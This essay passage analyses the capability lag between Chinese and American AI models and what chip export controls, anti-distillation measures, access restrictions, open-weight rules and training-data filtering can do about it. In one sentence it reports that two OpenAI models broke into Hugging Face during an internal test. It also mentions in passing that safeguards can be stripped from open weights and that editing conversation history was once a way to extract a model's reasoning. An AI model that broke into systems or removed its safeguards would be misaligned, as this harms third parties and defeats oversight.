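Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that may be used to train a frontier model. The lag data are consistent with this distinction. Once weights are public, a hacking attempt costs a few dollars, and no plausible chip control would prevent it.

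Lags at the frontier can show whether Chinese developers are keeping up, but not whether they have the chips that export controls are meant to deny them. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes an April 2026 investigation which found that China uses both legal and illegal means to advance its AI and chip industries. A short lag could therefore mean that chips matter less than people think, or that developers are getting restricted chips despite the controls.

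Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was "very little agreement" on the goal of the controls, which makes it hard to define success. A seven-month lead might satisfy an official who wants American companies to sell the best product, but not one who wants to keep a capability out of China permanently.

### Limits on distillation

American companies can make distillation harder without waiting for a law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic tightened the separation between its models and stopped users from editing conversation history, which was a way to extract the model's reasoning.

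If copying and distillation together cut a follower's wait from ten months to five, as in the rough calculation based on Epoch AI's guess, then blocking both completely would add about five months to the buffer. Blocking only distillation, and only partly, would add less. We can't tell from lags how much less, because a follower that loses one source of data may switch to another or spend more on its own research.

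Kimi K3 came close to American models on many tests but was far behind in hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This is plausible because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so their outputs contain few good examples to learn from. If this explanation is right, refusals also slow followers down. But any such effect didn't last long, since GLM-5.3 was building complete attacks by September.

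### Restricted access to the strongest models

Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos Preview, but the US government restricted its successors further. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide.

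Restricting access to the most capable models also shuts out defenders who aren't approved to use them. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* says that the most capable hacking models are available to only a few hundred approved organisations, chosen without knowing who will be attacked next. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help defend itself. One case doesn't show that open weights favour defenders overall, but it is a reason to count the defenders they help as well as the attackers.

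Lag data can show how long restricting a model limits access to its capabilities. Another company had a comparable closed model a few weeks after Mythos Preview, and an open model came close after about five months. The data can't show how many attacks the delay prevented or how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities anyone fixed in time. To find out, we would need to know when users installed the patches.

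### Rules on open weights

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, which they compare with the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a narrow rule is easier to defend than a general one because it would leave most open models unaffected. The agreement would need China's cooperation, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two countries could work together against misuse by non-state actors.

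US rules have usually focused on closed models rather than open ones. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the export framework of January 2025 covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government's new voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly doesn't cover open models so far either, even though they can't be recalled after release.

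In the summer of 2026 the debate turned to Chinese open models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that officials were considering limits on government purchases, security warnings and other pressure short of a ban. The Commerce Department had also examined adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would bar Americans from dealing with them without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

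Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not imposed a blanket ban or listed any company over distillation. The first recommendations in the House committees' November report are to build an American alternative and to find out which Chinese models are already in use.

A ban on using Chinese models might reduce American companies' dependence on them, but it would do little against criminals, who can download the weights anyway. Restricting American open models would probably not lengthen the buffer either. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was much further behind the frontier at release than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the first open model to reach a capability would still have been Chinese. Just Security makes the same argument and adds that shutting down American open models would push users around the world towards Chinese ones.

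Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but also rejects exempting open models from risk requirements. The lag estimates give this view some support. If an open release comes months after a closed one, governments have time to learn from the closed model which abilities to test for before the weights are public.

### When a follower holds back

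Followers can lengthen the buffer themselves by delaying the release of their weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly delay a release for safety reasons. The company said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests. That screening applies only when people use the model through Z.ai, and the House committees say anyone with the weights can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

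Moonshot tried a method that is harder to reverse, removing cyberattack material from the training data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

Converted to odds, the predecessor's score was about 0.5, the filtered model's 4.3 and the unfiltered model's 9.5. On a logarithmic scale, filtering removed about 27% of the improvement since the predecessor. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, 99 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro, so if progress was steady, filtering set the model back about four weeks. This is a rough estimate from one test, and scores near the maximum are hard to compare. Someone could also train the missing material back in, but they would have to find it first.

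Four weeks is a useful addition to a five-month buffer. But it lasts only if no other open developer releases an unfiltered model of similar strength, which Moonshot can't control. The filtering also makes the overall lag a worse guide to the lag in hacking, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been closer to the frontier in hacking without it.

According to the House committees, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the open-weight lag would grow, and an observer could easily mistake that for an effect of American policy.

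### Would the lag be the same without controls?

The seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American developers could have arisen whether or not chip controls had any effect. With free access to chips, Chinese developers might have been three months behind, in which case the controls added four, or they might have been seven months behind anyway, in which case the controls did nothing. Even a shrinking lag doesn't prove that controls failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them. A Lawfare article that calls it a fallacy to think denial keeps the United States ahead may be right, but the lag alone can't establish that.

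Comparing lags before and after the US chip controls would help show their effect, but the first broad controls date from October 2022 and Epoch AI's series starts in 2023. Extending the series backwards would be difficult because there were few comparable language models before then. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also set off a rush of investment worldwide, so the controls weren't the only thing that changed.

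A better test would use followers that can buy chips freely, such as Mistral in France, as a comparison group. Suppose the US tightens its controls, and a year later the lag of Chinese developers has risen from 6 months to 9 while Mistral's has risen from 10 to 11. The one-month rise probably reflects faster progress at the frontier, which affects everyone. The effect of the controls is the difference between the two changes:

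(9 − 6) − (11 − 10) = 2 months

This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which researchers could check using data from several earlier years. Any effect could also take a long time to appear, because companies stockpile chips and a model released this month may have used hardware bought long ago. Loosening the controls would be equally informative, since the lag of Chinese developers should then fall relative to Mistral's.

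Researchers could make a similar comparison inside China, where Z.ai is on the Entity List and other developers are not. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in September 2026, so the listing didn't stop the company, but it may have slowed it. They could compare Z.ai's lag before and after the listing with the lags of similar companies that stayed off the list, and check whether Z.ai's supply of computing power fell. If the supply didn't change, a growing lag must have another cause.

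Anthropic's October 2026 changes provide a starting date for a test of distillation. If the changes work, developers that relied heavily on Claude should fall behind those that relied on other models or on their own data, and the difference should appear in models trained after October. The test requires knowing which developers used Claude and how much. Anthropic's account records could supply part of that information, but they would not link usage through resellers and false names to the developers responsible.
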